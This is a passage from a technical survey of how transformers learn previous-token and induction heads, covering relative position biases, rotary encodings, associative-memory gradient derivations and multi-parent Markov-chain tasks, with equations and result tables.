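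For the two-state chain of the previous section, with $T=20$, the first updates are as follows, again in units of $\eta_1\beta_0/ST$.

| Offset | Relative bias | Table, row 4 | Table, row 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (itself) | −0.253 | −0.031 | −0.001 |
| 1 (parent) | +0.682 | +0.059 | +0.017 |
| 2 | −0.163 | −0.031 | −0.001 |
| 3 | +0.106 | +0.002 | +0.005 |

At the same step size, sharing one offset moves the parent's score in row 20 about 41 times as far as training a separate entry for that row. Rows 2 to 5 alone supply 41% of the shared update. A larger step size would also speed up training of the separate entries, but their rows would still change at different rates. Apart from the common factor, the last row's update shrinks like $1/T$, while the shared update, which sums along the diagonal, grows like $\log T$.

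A bias trained on 20 positions also applies at position 1,000, for which a table of 20 rows has no entry. But at position 1,000 the softmax spreads weight over many more other tokens. With $r_1=5$ and all other biases at zero, the previous token gets 89% of the weight at position 20 and only 13% at position 1,000. With $r_1=10$, it still gets 96% at position 1,000.

The bias fails on irregular graphs. In a sequence of input–output pairs, offset one is right for every output, but it also makes each input copy the unrelated output before it. In a long sequence, half of the second layer's matches are then spurious, and the prediction becomes $\tfrac12\pi+\tfrac12\mu$ even when both layers are sharp. For the chain that repeats a token with probability 0.8, the model would predict a repeat with probability 0.65. The random graphs that Nichani and colleagues used would be worse, because on average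 9.5 of the 20 positions have a parent, and the parent is one place back for only 1.8 of them.

### Spatial structure in images

*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) gives an early result on learning a full table. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The proof uses artificial images whose $D$ patches fall into fixed, hidden sets of $C$ patches each. In each image, one randomly chosen set carries the label, and all its patches contain the same feature vector multiplied by that label, +1 or −1. Every other patch contains either the feature with a random sign or only noise. The randomly signed patches outnumber the informative ones, and any model that bases its prediction only on the sum of one linear score per patch misclassifies at least an eighth of the images.

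The attention scores depend only on positions. Gradient descent trains the off-diagonal scores and one value vector $v$, which detects the feature. Each position's attention-weighted sum then passes through $x^p+\nu x$, with $p$ odd and at least 3. The power $x^p$ gives more weight to sets whose patches agree. Suppose $p=3$ and attention stays within a set of four patches. Four patches with value 1 average 1 and contribute $1^3=1$, while one −1 and three zeros average −1/4 and contribute only −1/64.

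Jelassi and colleagues prove that each patch's $C$ largest scores end up on its own set. Under the population loss, the symmetry of the data limits the table of scores to three values, with a fixed one on the diagonal, one for pairs in the same set and one for all other pairs. This symmetry produces a kind of sharing that a relative bias has by design. At first mainly $v$ grows. Growing $v$ alone cannot reduce the loss far, so the within-set score then rises, after which $v$ grows again. That analysis initializes $v$ in the direction of the true feature, which a learner would not know, but a second theorem covers random initialization and polynomially many training images.

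The task does not require this outcome, since the same paper constructs a one-layer transformer that classifies almost perfectly even though each patch's largest scores all lie outside its set. But the learned table is useful for later tasks. If the attention is frozen, the model can learn to detect a new feature from a number of examples polylogarithmic in $D$, while a method with no information about the sets needs a power of $D$.

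The inputs have to contain the structure, too. A vision transformer reached a low test error on patches of independent Gaussian noise labelled by a small convolutional network, but its position vectors did not show the network's pattern. Jelassi and colleagues cut real images from CIFAR-100 into blocks and shuffled the blocks the same way in every image. The transformer's accuracy did not change, but two convolutional networks became less accurate when the blocks were small. When the shuffle was undone, the transformer's learned position similarities showed local neighbourhoods, which a bias based on distances in the shuffled image could not have represented. On ImageNet, attention based only on position reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary attention.

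### A proof for relative biases

*What One Cannot, Two Can* analyses gradient descent for a model with a relative bias, trained on first-order Markov chains. The reduced model has one trainable number per offset, plus a second-layer match strength that corresponds to $\beta$. For 20 tokens, it has 21 trainable numbers, compared with 310 in the table version with an alphabet of 10. As in the earlier proof, training has two stages, with the offset scores learned first and the match strength second.

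The proof of stage one compares offsets within each row, as in the argument above. The score for offset one grows without bound, while the softmax limits the growth of the others. The model then matches the one Nichani and colleagues analysed, so the paper uses their lemmas for stage two and for chains outside the prior. The bound on the excess loss has the same form as the one for the table, so the theorem does not show that sharing speeds up training, even though the first gradients suggest that it does.

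The proof keeps most of the earlier proof's simplifications, including unlimited data, a uniformly drawn last token, transition probabilities that average $1/S$ and a first layer without access to token content. It also fixes the feed-forward layers at their ideal output, which for a first-order chain is the current token. It omits normalisation in stage one and restores it in stage two, where it has little effect because the copied vectors are already nearly one-hot. For higher-order chains, the paper gives only a local analysis, in which one first-layer head is already correct and training adjusts the other head's offset scores.

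An experiment with a complete two-layer, single-head transformer suggests that the offsets do not depend on these simplifications. After training on third-order chains, its first-layer attention increased from offset one to offset three and dropped to zero beyond that.

### Offsets on a grid

In a cellular automaton, all cells of a grid update at once, each based on the states of the cells around it one step earlier. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, turned such grids into token sequences, row by row, with a separator after each row. Each sequence follows a new rule, which the model must infer from context, but the neighbourhood always has the same shape. The grids wrap around, so opposite edges are adjacent.

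On a ring of 16 cells, one time step takes 17 tokens. A cell's parents are its left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour, all one step earlier, which are 18, 17 and 16 places back. At each token, the model must also predict the next cell, whose parents are 17, 16 and 15 places back. The first layer therefore has to learn four offsets, 15 to 18. On a 6 × 6 grid, where the parents are the cell itself and its four direct neighbours, it has to learn eight: 34, 35, 40, 41, 42, 43, 48 and 49. The distances differ near the edges.

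The two-layer transformers had freely learned absolute position vectors and were given no information about the grid. Some had one first-layer head per offset, and others had a single head followed by a feed-forward layer. After training on 50 million sequences per setting, they predicted at least 99.99% of cells correctly when continuing sequences from unseen deterministic rules. On random rules, their predictions were within 0.005 nats of a predictor that counts earlier cases. The first layer attended substantially to the expected cells. Blocking those cells lowered accuracy, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect.

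Kazemian and colleagues compare position encodings by proof rather than experiment. On the ring of 16, the left neighbour of cell 0 is cell 15, only 2 places back, while the token 31 places back is an irrelevant cell from two steps earlier. For correct attention, the relative bias must satisfy $r_2>r_{31}$. For cell 14, the cell two to the right is cell 0, which is 31 places back, while the token 2 places back is irrelevant. This requires $r_{31}>r_2$, so no single relative bias works for both cells. In two or more dimensions, dividing the offsets among several heads does not remove the conflict if the neighbourhood extends beyond one row. The theorem concerns a single layer on a wrapped grid. A bias based on distance in the grid, instead of the sequence, would avoid the problem.

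Absolute position vectors can also share what they learn across rows. Give cell $z$ on a ring of $W$ cells the vector $p_z=(\cos\frac{2\pi z}{W},\sin\frac{2\pi z}{W})$, and let the score matrix be a rotation by $\delta$ cells. Then

$$p_z^\top A\,p_{z'}=\cos\frac{2\pi(z'-z-\delta)}{W},$$

which is largest at $z'=z+\delta$ for every $z$. One small matrix stores the offset, and all positions contribute to its gradient. Kazemian and colleagues prove a general version, in which the required number of position coordinates depends on the neighbourhood and not on the size of the grid. But this is a construction, and they do not analyse how gradient descent finds it.

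### Rotary encodings

Rotary encodings, which many current language models use, build such a rotation into attention itself. They split the query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes

$$\sum_m |q^{(m)}|\,|k^{(m)}|\cos\!\big(\phi^{(m)}+(i-j)\,\omega_m\big),$$

where $\phi^{(m)}$ is the angle between query and key before the rotation and $\omega_m$ is a fixed frequency. If all tokens had the same query and the same key, this would be a relative bias made of cosines. In general, token content affects the size and angle of every term, so the gradient no longer reduces to a sum over diagonals with one signal per offset.

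In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) prove that a head needs only one frequency to look back by a chosen number of places, up to a fixed maximum length. In their construction, all keys point in the same direction and the query's angle selects the offset. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training reaches them. They also trained a 12-layer rotary transformer to follow chains of numbers, where each number gives how many places to jump back. The model learned one-jump problems first and four-jump problems last, as positional heads appeared layer by layer, and the keys and queries in one layer resembled those in the proof.

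A single frequency needs a large amplitude to single out one offset. With $\omega=2\pi/20$, the score peaks once every 20 places. The peak exceeds the scores of neighbouring offsets by only $1-\cos\omega=0.049$ times the amplitude, so a lead of 5 requires an amplitude of about 100. If the peak recurs every 200 places instead, the same lead requires an amplitude of about 10,000. Real models combine many frequencies, which eases this problem. Even so, Urrutia and colleagues found that models handled much longer inputs when the task required matching letters than when it required counting places.

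Rotary encodings have an advantage when the right distance depends on a token's content. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer models to classify the distance between two marker words. Models with rotary encodings learned fastest and generalised best, those with absolute encodings came second, and those with learned relative biases failed. This failure is not evidence against using relative biases for Markov chains, where the offset is the same for every token. In the rotary model, one first-layer head did nearly all the positional processing, and removing it cut accuracy by about 60%.

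Gradient results exist for parts of the rotary case. *LeRoPE* (2026) derives the gradient for trainable frequencies. Each pair of tokens contributes in proportion to the distance between them, and the contributions should roughly cancel unless the gradients of the scores have periodic structure. This result describes how the frequencies change. A theorem like the one for relative biases would also have to follow the query and key matrices until they select offset one.

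### A causal mask without encodings

Without any position encoding, a first-layer attention score depends only on the two tokens, so identical tokens get equal scores at every position. The first layer therefore can't contain a previous-token head, and the two-layer circuit needs at least one more layer below it. The causal mask still provides some positional information, because each position averages over a different number of tokens. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier proof that a first layer can recover positions in this way and that later layers can imitate relative encodings.

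Their theorem explains why training is slow to produce positional attention without positional encodings. If all tokens in a sequence are identical, every head without encodings attends uniformly, and the query and key matrices get no gradient. Token embeddings normally start out small, so they are nearly equal. If they differ from their running averages by at most a small $\varepsilon$, then with high probability the gradient towards any positional pattern is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ in every layer, and the constant does not depend on the sequence length. With rotary attention, this gradient is non-zero even when all tokens are identical.

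Gelberg and colleagues also measured the gradients at the start of training. In every layer, the gradients towards a previous-token head were smaller without positional encodings, and the gap widened with depth. When trained on 16 billion tokens, the model without encodings had a higher loss throughout. The theorem applies only near the starting weights, so it predicts a slow start but not which heads form later.

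The positional information from a causal mask may also be a poor basis for an exact offset. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes this information to the similarity of nearby embeddings. Averaging over earlier tokens can produce such similarity. If token vectors are independent with mean zero, the averages over the first $i$ and the first $j>i$ tokens have a correlation of $\sqrt{i/j}$. The average at position 20 therefore has a correlation of 0.97 with the average at position 19 and 0.95 with the one at position 18, so those two positions are hard to tell apart. In experiments with strong positional biases in the training data, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that a causal mask alone let the model learn a bias only towards the start of the sequence, while sinusoidal and rotary encodings let it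 learn biases at both ends.

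## Previous-token attention as an associative memory

A rotation can store one offset for a whole ring of cells because the position vectors there follow a regular pattern. Random position vectors have no such pattern, so a score matrix has to store each pair of neighbouring positions separately. Bietti and colleagues analyse this case by treating weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors and return one member of a pair when given the other. Their calculation starts at an earlier stage of training than the causal-graph theorem does, with an untrained output matrix and no attention pattern in either layer. In this setting, gradient descent can learn the previous-token head only after it has learned the rest of the circuit.

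### Storing pairs in a matrix

If $u$ has length one, the outer product $vu^\top$ is a matrix that turns $u$ into $v$. A weighted sum of outer products stores several pairs at once:

$$W=\sum_n \alpha_n\,v_n u_n^\top .$$

If the $u_n$ are orthonormal and the $v_n$ are also orthonormal, then $v_m^\top W u_n$ equals $\alpha_n$ when $m=n$ and zero otherwise.

A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors but many more nearly orthogonal ones. If each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance $1/d$, a vector has length close to one, and the inner product of two such vectors is typically of size $1/\sqrt d$. This is about 0.09 for $d=128$, the dimension in most of the experiments by Bietti and colleagues.

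In this form, a previous-token head is the matrix

$$A^{(1)}=\sum_{t=2}^{T}p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top .$$

The score $p_t^\top A^{(1)}p_s$ is then about 1 for $s=t-1$ and about 0 for other positions. With $T=256$, the matrix stores 255 pairs in 128 dimensions. The small overlaps add up, but their signs are random, so the scores of wrong positions have a standard deviation of only about 0.18, and the previous position usually still has the highest score. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes later work by Kim and colleagues on how many such pairs a single gradient step can recover when there are more pairs than dimensions.

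A lead of 1 is too small for the softmax to concentrate attention on the previous token. At position 20, the previous token would get 12.5% of the weight, compared with 5% under uniform attention. Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 raises the 12.5% to 99.9% if the overlaps are negligible.

Multiplying an embedding by a random matrix gives a vector nearly orthogonal to the original and to all the other embeddings. A first-layer head with a random value matrix $V_1$ therefore writes the token $s$ into later positions as $V_1e_s$, and the second layer can distinguish this copy from a position's own token. The disentangled transformer separates the two by storing them in different coordinates.

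### A task with fixed and changing pairs

The training sequences are 256 characters long, use an alphabet of $S=65$ characters, and imitate the letter statistics of Shakespeare's plays. Most characters have the same successor probabilities in every sequence, and a model can store these global bigrams in its weights. The exceptions are a few trigger tokens, each of which is always followed by the same output token within a sequence. The output tokens are drawn anew for each sequence, uniformly in most experiments. For example, "t" might always be followed by "k" in one sequence and by "m" in the next. A model cannot predict the output at the trigger's first occurrence, but from the second occurrence on it can look up which token followed the trigger earlier. The triggers themselves are either the same in all sequences (fixed) or drawn anew for each one (random).

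To see which matrix learns what, Bietti and colleagues freeze the token embeddings $e_s$, the output embeddings $u_s$, the position vectors $p_t$ and the value matrices $V_1$ and $V_2$ at random values. Training changes only the two score matrices, the second layer's output matrix $O$ and a linear feed-forward matrix $F$. The model's logit for token $k$, meaning its score before the final softmax, is the inner product of $u_k$ with the final vector. The matrix $A^{(1)}$ above solves the task together with

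$$A^{(2)}=\sum_{q}e_q\,(V_1e_q)^\top,\qquad O=\sum_{s}u_s\,(V_2e_s)^\top,\qquad F=\sum_{s,s'}\log\pi(s'\mid s)\,u_{s'}e_s^\top .$$

$A^{(2)}$ matches the current token with positions that hold a copy of it, for every possible trigger $q$. $O$ turns the token found there into a prediction, and $F$ stores the global bigrams.

### What one gradient step stores

Consider a single trainable matrix $W$ with input $x$, correct label $y$ and logits $u_k^\top Wx$. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus one for the correct label, and simply the predicted probability for the others. The downhill direction is therefore

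$$-\nabla_W L=\sum_k u_k\,\mathbb E\big[(\mathbf 1\{y=k\}-\hat p(k\mid x))\,x\big]^\top .$$

This is already a sum of outer products. If training starts from $W=0$ and all labels are equally common, every prediction is $1/S$, and one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$W_1=\frac{\eta}{S}\sum_k u_k\big(\mathbb E[x\mid y=k]-\mathbb E[x]\big)^\top .$$

Each label becomes associated with the difference between the average input for that label and the average input overall. Any part of the input $x$ that is unrelated to the label has the same average in both, so it cancels.

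Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with the input $x=e_y+p_t$, where $t$ is a random position that has nothing to do with the label. The average input is $e_k+\bar p$ for label $k$ and $\bar e+\bar p$ overall, with bars for averages over all tokens or positions. The position part $\bar p$ drops out, which leaves

$$W_1=\frac{\eta}{S}\sum_k u_k(e_k-\bar e)^\top,\qquad u_k^\top W_1(e_y+p_t)\approx\frac{\eta}{S}\Big(\mathbf 1\{k=y\}-\frac1S\Big).$$

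With 65 labels, the correct logit is 0.985 and each wrong one is −0.015, in units of $\eta/S$. After a single step, the classifier is almost perfect and does not depend on position, even though position made up half of the input. In 128 dimensions, however, chance overlap between the position vector and the token embeddings would shift each logit by about $0.09\,\eta/S$.

### From the output matrix down to the first layer

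Applying the same calculation three times yields the induction circuit. The setting is simpler than in the experiments, with one random trigger, all distributions uniform, and a loss that counts only the prediction at the trigger's second occurrence. The trigger appears at position $m$ and again at the final position $T$, so the output token is at $m+1$. All three trainable matrices start at zero, and each takes one gradient step.

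**Output matrix.** Both layers attend uniformly at first, so the input to $O$ is an average over the whole sequence. The only token whose distribution depends on the label is the one at $m+1$. With 1,000 tokens and a length of 20, token $k$ occurs about 1.02 times in sequences whose answer is $k$, and 0.02 times in an average sequence. The step on $O$ stores this difference:

$$u_k^\top O\,V_2e_j\approx\frac{\eta}{ST}\,\mathbf 1\{j=k\}.$$

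It also stores a spurious association, because the first layer has mixed the output token into every later position. If the output token is at position 10 of 20, this association is about 0.77 times as strong as the correct one. Predictions are still close to chance, since a model that only has information about which tokens occurred cannot distinguish the answer from the other tokens in the sequence.

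**Second-layer scores.** The gradient of $A^{(2)}$ contains the factor $u_k^\top OV_2e_{s_t}$, which measures how much attending to position $t$ would raise the logit of the correct answer. If $O$ were zero, this factor and the gradient would both be zero. After the step on $O$, the factor distinguishes the position of the output token from the others. The gradient then depends on how what the first layer has written at that position differs from what it has written at an average position.

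Because the first layer still attends uniformly, it has written a running average of the tokens so far. The trigger is missing from this average before position $m$, and its share shrinks as more tokens follow. In a sequence of length 20 with the trigger at position 9, the trigger makes up 10% of the average at position 10, but its mean share over all positions is only 4.6%. The current token, which is again the trigger, therefore becomes associated with its own copy $V_1e_q$, which is the match an induction head needs.

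**First-layer scores.** Predictions remain poor after the second step. Every position after the trigger contains some of it, so the second layer attends to all of them. It would help if position $m+1$ held a purer copy. For positions $s\le t$, the step on $A^{(1)}$ gives

$$p_t^\top A^{(1)}p_s\approx \frac{C}{t}\Big[P(m=t-1)\Big(\mathbf 1\{s=t-1\}-\frac1t\Big)+O\Big(\frac1S\Big)\Big].$$

Attending from $t$ to $s$ helps when $t$ holds the output token and $s$ holds the trigger. For $s=t-1$, this happens whenever the trigger first occurs at $t-1$. For any other $s$, it happens only by chance, with probability about $1/S$. The constant $C$ has the strengths of the associations in $O$ and $A^{(2)}$ as factors, so it is zero if either association is missing. If both are present, a large gradient step concentrates the softmax attention on the previous token.

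The formula also implies that the model learns previous-token attention more slowly at late positions. The factor $1/t$ arises because attention starts out uniform over $t$ positions. Even if the trigger is equally likely to appear first at any position, the update at position 200 is about a tenth of the update at position 20. In real text, a common letter usually first appears early, which makes $P(m=t-1)$ smaller at late positions and widens the gap.

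### Where the argument is heuristic

Nichani and colleagues call this argument heuristic, and they simplify at nearly every step. They treat random embeddings as orthogonal, without working out how large $d$ must be for this to be a good approximation for all the pairs at once. They assume unlimited data and impose the order of the three steps. To compute the second step, they change the architecture so that only the token and position embeddings serve as queries and values, and only the first layer's outputs serve as keys. For the third step, they replace the second softmax with a linear approximation.

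The third step also lets the first layer's scores depend on position alone. Like the causal-graph theorem, it therefore doesn't explain why the head uses position instead of content.

The proof needs a very large alphabet to keep the error terms small. In the second step, the signal is of order $1/T$ and the bound on accidental repetitions is of order $T/S$, so the alphabet size $S$ must be much larger than $T^2$, which is 65,536 for a sequence length of 256. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and expect a finer analysis to improve it. Their experiments used an alphabet of 65, so they test whether the mechanism still works far outside the range the proof covers.

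### What the trained networks learned

Bietti and colleagues first trained a standard two-layer transformer with one head per layer. From a trigger's second occurrence onward, the model predicted the output token with over 99% accuracy for fixed triggers and 95% for random ones, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to those tokens, which is consistent with $A^{(2)}$ storing a list of them. With random triggers, it responded to every repeated token.

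The experiments on the simplified model measured recall, the share of intended pairs for which a matrix gives the right partner the highest score. They removed $F$, trained only on predictable output tokens, and froze some matrices for the first 300 steps. Training the two score matrices without the output matrix achieved nothing. The output matrix, trained alone, learned the correct associations under nearly uniform attention, although accuracy stayed low. This agrees with the first step of the derivation. In a separate check, the conditional averages that define this step contained a usable signal after tens of thousands of tokens, and the signal was stronger in higher dimensions.

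The evidence for the order in which the two attention layers learn is weaker. The second layer learned more easily with the first frozen than the first did with the second frozen, but training both together worked better than either. The layers probably reinforce each other, so the strict sequence in the derivation is an idealisation.

In the first layer, recall for the first 64 positions rose much faster than for later ones, as the formula predicts. Even after training, the stored associations were weaker at late positions.

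When all matrices were trained together on all tokens, the model learned the global bigrams first, because the current token's embedding reaches $F$ directly and predicts most successors well, while the attention layers at first supply mostly noise. The recall of $O$ also improved early, but predictions from context barely improved until the score matrices did. These predictions took longer to improve with fewer triggers, with rare fixed triggers, and with random instead of fixed triggers. Judging from recall, Bietti and colleagues suspect that having fewer triggers or rare fixed ones slows down $O$, which is then trained on fewer output tokens, and that random triggers slow down the score matrices, because $A^{(2)}$ has to store more tokens.

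When the output tokens were drawn from the global bigram probabilities instead of uniformly, the model learned $O$ and $A^{(2)}$ less well and did worse on unusual outputs. Recall in the first layer was about the same in both cases, presumably because copying the previous token is useful whatever the output is.

The results were similar in a fuller model with trained embeddings, normalisation and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the previous-token copying, while several second-layer heads shared the induction step.

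Global and in-context predictions can conflict, because the model adds their logits. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, work out the sum for a hand-set circuit with sharp attention. If token $v$ has followed the current token $q$ in $f(v)$ earlier cases, its logit is approximately

$$\log\pi(v\mid q)+\tau\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'}f(v')},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the output matrix. Suppose $v$ has followed $q$ every time in this sequence but has a global probability of 0.001, while another token has a global probability of 0.5. Then $v$ wins only if $\tau$ exceeds 6.2. If two equally rare successors have each followed $q$ half the time, $\tau$ has to exceed 12.4. In a model that Wang and Sato trained on pairs of capitals and countries, global predictions were indeed more common when a prompt contained two conflicting pairs equally often.

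### A large alphabet or a long sequence

Nichani and colleagues assume the opposite, that sequences are much longer than the alphabet. Each assumption suits its task. In the trigger task, the successor is always the same, so one earlier example is enough, and a large alphabet makes the output token unlikely to appear elsewhere by chance. In the causal-graph task, the successor is random, so the model has to average over many examples.

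In both analyses, the upper parts of the circuit come first. The causal-graph proof trains the first layer before the second, but its reduced model starts with the correct output matrix and a weak version of the correct match, $\beta_0I$. The derivation by Bietti and colleagues also explains how these parts could arise from zero, but it gives only the associations after single steps, whereas the causal-graph theorem covers training to the end and bounds the final loss.

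Neither analysis covers the Shakespeare experiments. With 65 characters and 256 positions, they are closer to the long-sequence regime, but they violate the theorem's assumptions about the transition matrices because triggers have deterministic successors and most other transitions are the same in every sequence. The circuit still forms, so neither ratio of alphabet size to sequence length seems necessary for it.

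### The same memory with relative positions

Wang and Sato repeat the three-step calculation with one change to the model. They drop the absolute position vectors and add to each first-layer key a fixed random vector $\mathbf r_{t-s}$ that depends on its distance from the query. The first two steps come out essentially as before. In the third, the matrix associates each token $v$ with the vector for distance one, and up to smaller terms

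$$e_v^\top A^{(1)}\mathbf r_1\;\propto\;\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{P(m=t-1)}{t}.$$

Here all the terms of this sum train the same association, so what the model learns at early positions also helps at late ones. A relative bias has the same effect because it sums the gradients along a diagonal, whereas with absolute positions each term trains only its own position.

Both versions then trained for 1,000 steps on sequences of length 256. The relative model stored over 90% of the intended associations. The absolute model failed to store most of those beyond position 128. The formula predicts slow but nonzero learning at late positions, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

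A further test used models trained on length 128 and evaluated on length 256.

| Position vectors | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 | Previous-token attention, first 128 | Previous-token attention, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The absolute model was not trained on positions beyond 128, so its failure there is unsurprising. Its much weaker previous-token attention within the first 128 positions is more informative.

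The re-analysis also helps explain why the head uses position. The first-layer keys contain token embeddings as well as relative vectors, so the gradient could have stored pairs of tokens. Wang and Sato find that such associations are only of order $1/S$. Triggers and outputs change from sequence to sequence, so no particular token regularly precedes another, while the distance between trigger and output is always one. The re-analysis keeps the other simplifications of the three-step argument, but it shows that the head learns to use position rather than content even when the keys include both.

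The resulting head depends on the token as well as the position. Its query is the current token, so it attends to the previous position only for tokens that have acquired the association with $\mathbf r_1$. Wang and Sato point out that the circuit does not activate for tokens absent from training, whereas a head that stores $p_tp_{t-1}^\top$ attends to the previous position whatever the token is.

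## Several parents and the division of work between heads

In most of the tasks discussed so far, each token has at most one parent, and a single first-layer head can copy it. When a token depends on several earlier tokens, the most direct circuit uses one head per parent. But the next-token loss doesn't determine which head copies which parent. Two heads that start with the same weights receive the same gradient at every step, so they stay identical and copy the same token.

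### One head per parent

Nichani and colleagues extend their causal-graph task by giving every non-root position exactly $k$ parents, $p(i)_1<\dots<p(i)_k$. The transition table then has one row for each combination of $k$ tokens. In a trigram model, for example, $k=2$ and the parents are the two preceding tokens. Their circuit has $k$ heads in the first layer, and head $\ell$ copies the $\ell$-th parent, so each position holds the tokens of all its parents. At the last position, $T$, the heads instead copy the parents of the token to be predicted. The second layer compares these copies with the ones each position holds, and adds a fixed match strength to a position's score for each parent that matches. As this strength grows, the last position attends only to positions where all $k$ parents match. Each comparison is between two copies made by the same head, so each head must copy the same-numbered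 parent at every position. Otherwise, the second layer could compare the nearer parent at one position with the farther parent at another.

A relative bias cannot treat the last position differently from the others. The circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues therefore uses plain copying heads at offsets 1 to $k$ and makes the shift in the second layer. It compares the last token with what each position copied from one place back, the second-to-last token with what it copied from two places back, and so on. Each lag $r$ has its own match strength $\beta_r$. For two parents, with $m_r=1$ if lag $r$ matches and 0 otherwise, the unnormalised attention weight is

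$$e^{\beta_1m_1+\beta_2m_2}=1+\gamma_1m_1+\gamma_2m_2+\gamma_1\gamma_2\,m_1m_2,\qquad \gamma_r=e^{\beta_r}-1 .$$

Only the last term depends on both parents. When the match strengths are small, this term is much smaller than the others (with $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=0.1$, for example, it is 0.01). The model can therefore use each parent separately before it can use the combination.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on chains with two parents and five tokens. Some were disentangled and others were standard, with normalisation, a feed-forward layer and 64-dimensional embeddings. In both kinds, one first-layer head copied the token at lag one and the other the token at lag two. Their prior made contexts that end in the same token likely to have similar successors. Under this prior, the trained disentangled model had a larger match strength for lag one than for lag two. If the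 strengths were 3 and 2 and all token combinations were equally common, positions that match on both tokens would get 54% of the attention, those that match only on the more recent token 29%, and those that match only on the older one 11%. A hand-built circuit in which only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were trainable predicted as well as the fully trained networks. D'Angelo and colleagues don't prove that this ordering of the strengths is optimal or analyse how the two heads came to differ.

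The experiments by Nichani and colleagues include less regular parents. They trained disentangled transformers with $k$ heads per layer on three graphs, in which the parents of position $i$ were

- $i-1$ and $i-2$,
- $i-1$ and $\lfloor (i-1)/2\rfloor$,
- $i-1$, $i-2$ and $i-3$.

In each case, every first-layer head learned to attend to one of the parents throughout the sequence. In the second graph, the distance to one of the parents grows with the position, so no head with a fixed offset could have attended to that parent throughout. The attention matrices started from random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01, because the heads would not have diverged from one another if they had started at zero, as in the single-parent experiments. Nichani and colleagues leave open how to prove that the heads divide the parents among themselves.

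Random starting weights remove the exact symmetry, but that alone doesn't explain why the heads move apart. If all match strengths equal a small $\beta_0$, the second softmax is nearly linear, and the loss is approximately

$$L\approx L_{\text{unigram}}-\beta_0\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}G\big(A^{(1)}_\ell\big),$$

with the same function $G$ for every head. At this order, the heads do not affect each other, and the loss is no lower when they copy different parents than when they all copy the best one. A benefit from dividing the parents appears only in the higher-order terms, such as the product $\gamma_1\gamma_2m_1m_2$.

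### Selecting a set of lags

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove convergence for chains with several parents. In their model, a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers selects which copied tokens to use. The first layer has one head for each of the last $M$ places, and each head has a relative bias and no access to token content. An empty token at the end stands for the token to be predicted, so the same offsets work there too. The feed-forward layer has a trainable weight $c_U$ for each set $U$ of up to $D$ heads. If head $h$ copies lag $h$, the second-layer score of position $i$ is

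$$a\sum_U p_U\,\mathbf 1\{\text{position } i \text{ matches on every lag in } U\},\qquad p_U=\frac{c_U^2}{\sum_{U'}c_{U'}^2}.$$

Dividing by the sum is a simplified form of layer normalisation, and it means one set's share can grow only if others shrink. With a window of three and sets of up to two heads, there are seven sets, including the empty one. The model then has 17 trainable numbers: nine biases, seven set weights and the match strength $a$.

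The proof is for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, with one component trained at a time. $\Delta$ is the gap between the best set and the second best under a criterion explained below.

| Stage | Trained part | Result | Duration, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set weights $c_U$ | The share of one set approaches 1 | $\log T/(a\Delta)$ |
| 2 | Biases of the heads | Each head in that set attends only to its own lag | $T/(a\Delta)$ |
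| 3 | Match strength $a$ | The second layer attends mostly to matching positions | until $a=(\log T)/8$ |

Since $a$ must start no larger than about $T^{-3/2}$, the second stage takes a time of at least order $T^{5/2}$.

In stage one, attention in the second layer is still nearly uniform. Raising the share of $U$ moves some attention to positions whose history matches the current one on $U$. The benefit depends on how many positions match and on how much more likely they are to hold the correct next token. If $Z_U$ denotes the tokens at the lags in $U$, the average benefit is

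$$\tilde I(U)=\mathbb E\Big[\mu(Z_U)\Big(\sum_s\frac{\mu(s\mid Z_U)^2}{\mu(s)}-1\Big)\Big],$$

and the logarithm of $c_U^2/c_{U'}^2$ grows at a rate proportional to $\tilde I(U)-\tilde I(U')$. Without the factor $\mu(Z_U)$, this would be the chi-squared mutual information between $Z_U$ and the next token. The factor penalises large sets, because any particular combination of many tokens is rare. If all combinations are equally common, it divides the mutual information by $S^{|U|}$. With three tokens in the alphabet, adding a second parent must then more than triple the mutual information to be worthwhile.

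When all combinations are equally common, the criterion always selects a single parent correctly. It also selects the right set of several parents if the feed-forward layer can only use sets of the right size. Otherwise, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the selected set may omit a parent or include a token that is not a parent. For example, suppose tokens are 0 or 1. In half of the sequences, the next token is 1 if the two preceding tokens differ, and in the other half it is 1 if they are equal, with a 10% error rate in both. Neither parent alone helps predict the next token. But applying the rule twice cancels the tokens in between, so the next token equals the one three places back, which is not a parent, 82% of the time.

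| Lags in the set | Chi-squared mutual information | Share of positions that match | $\tilde I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1/2 | 0.205 |
| 1 and 2 (the parents) | 0.64 | 1/4 | 0.160 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 0.41 | 1/4 | 0.102 |

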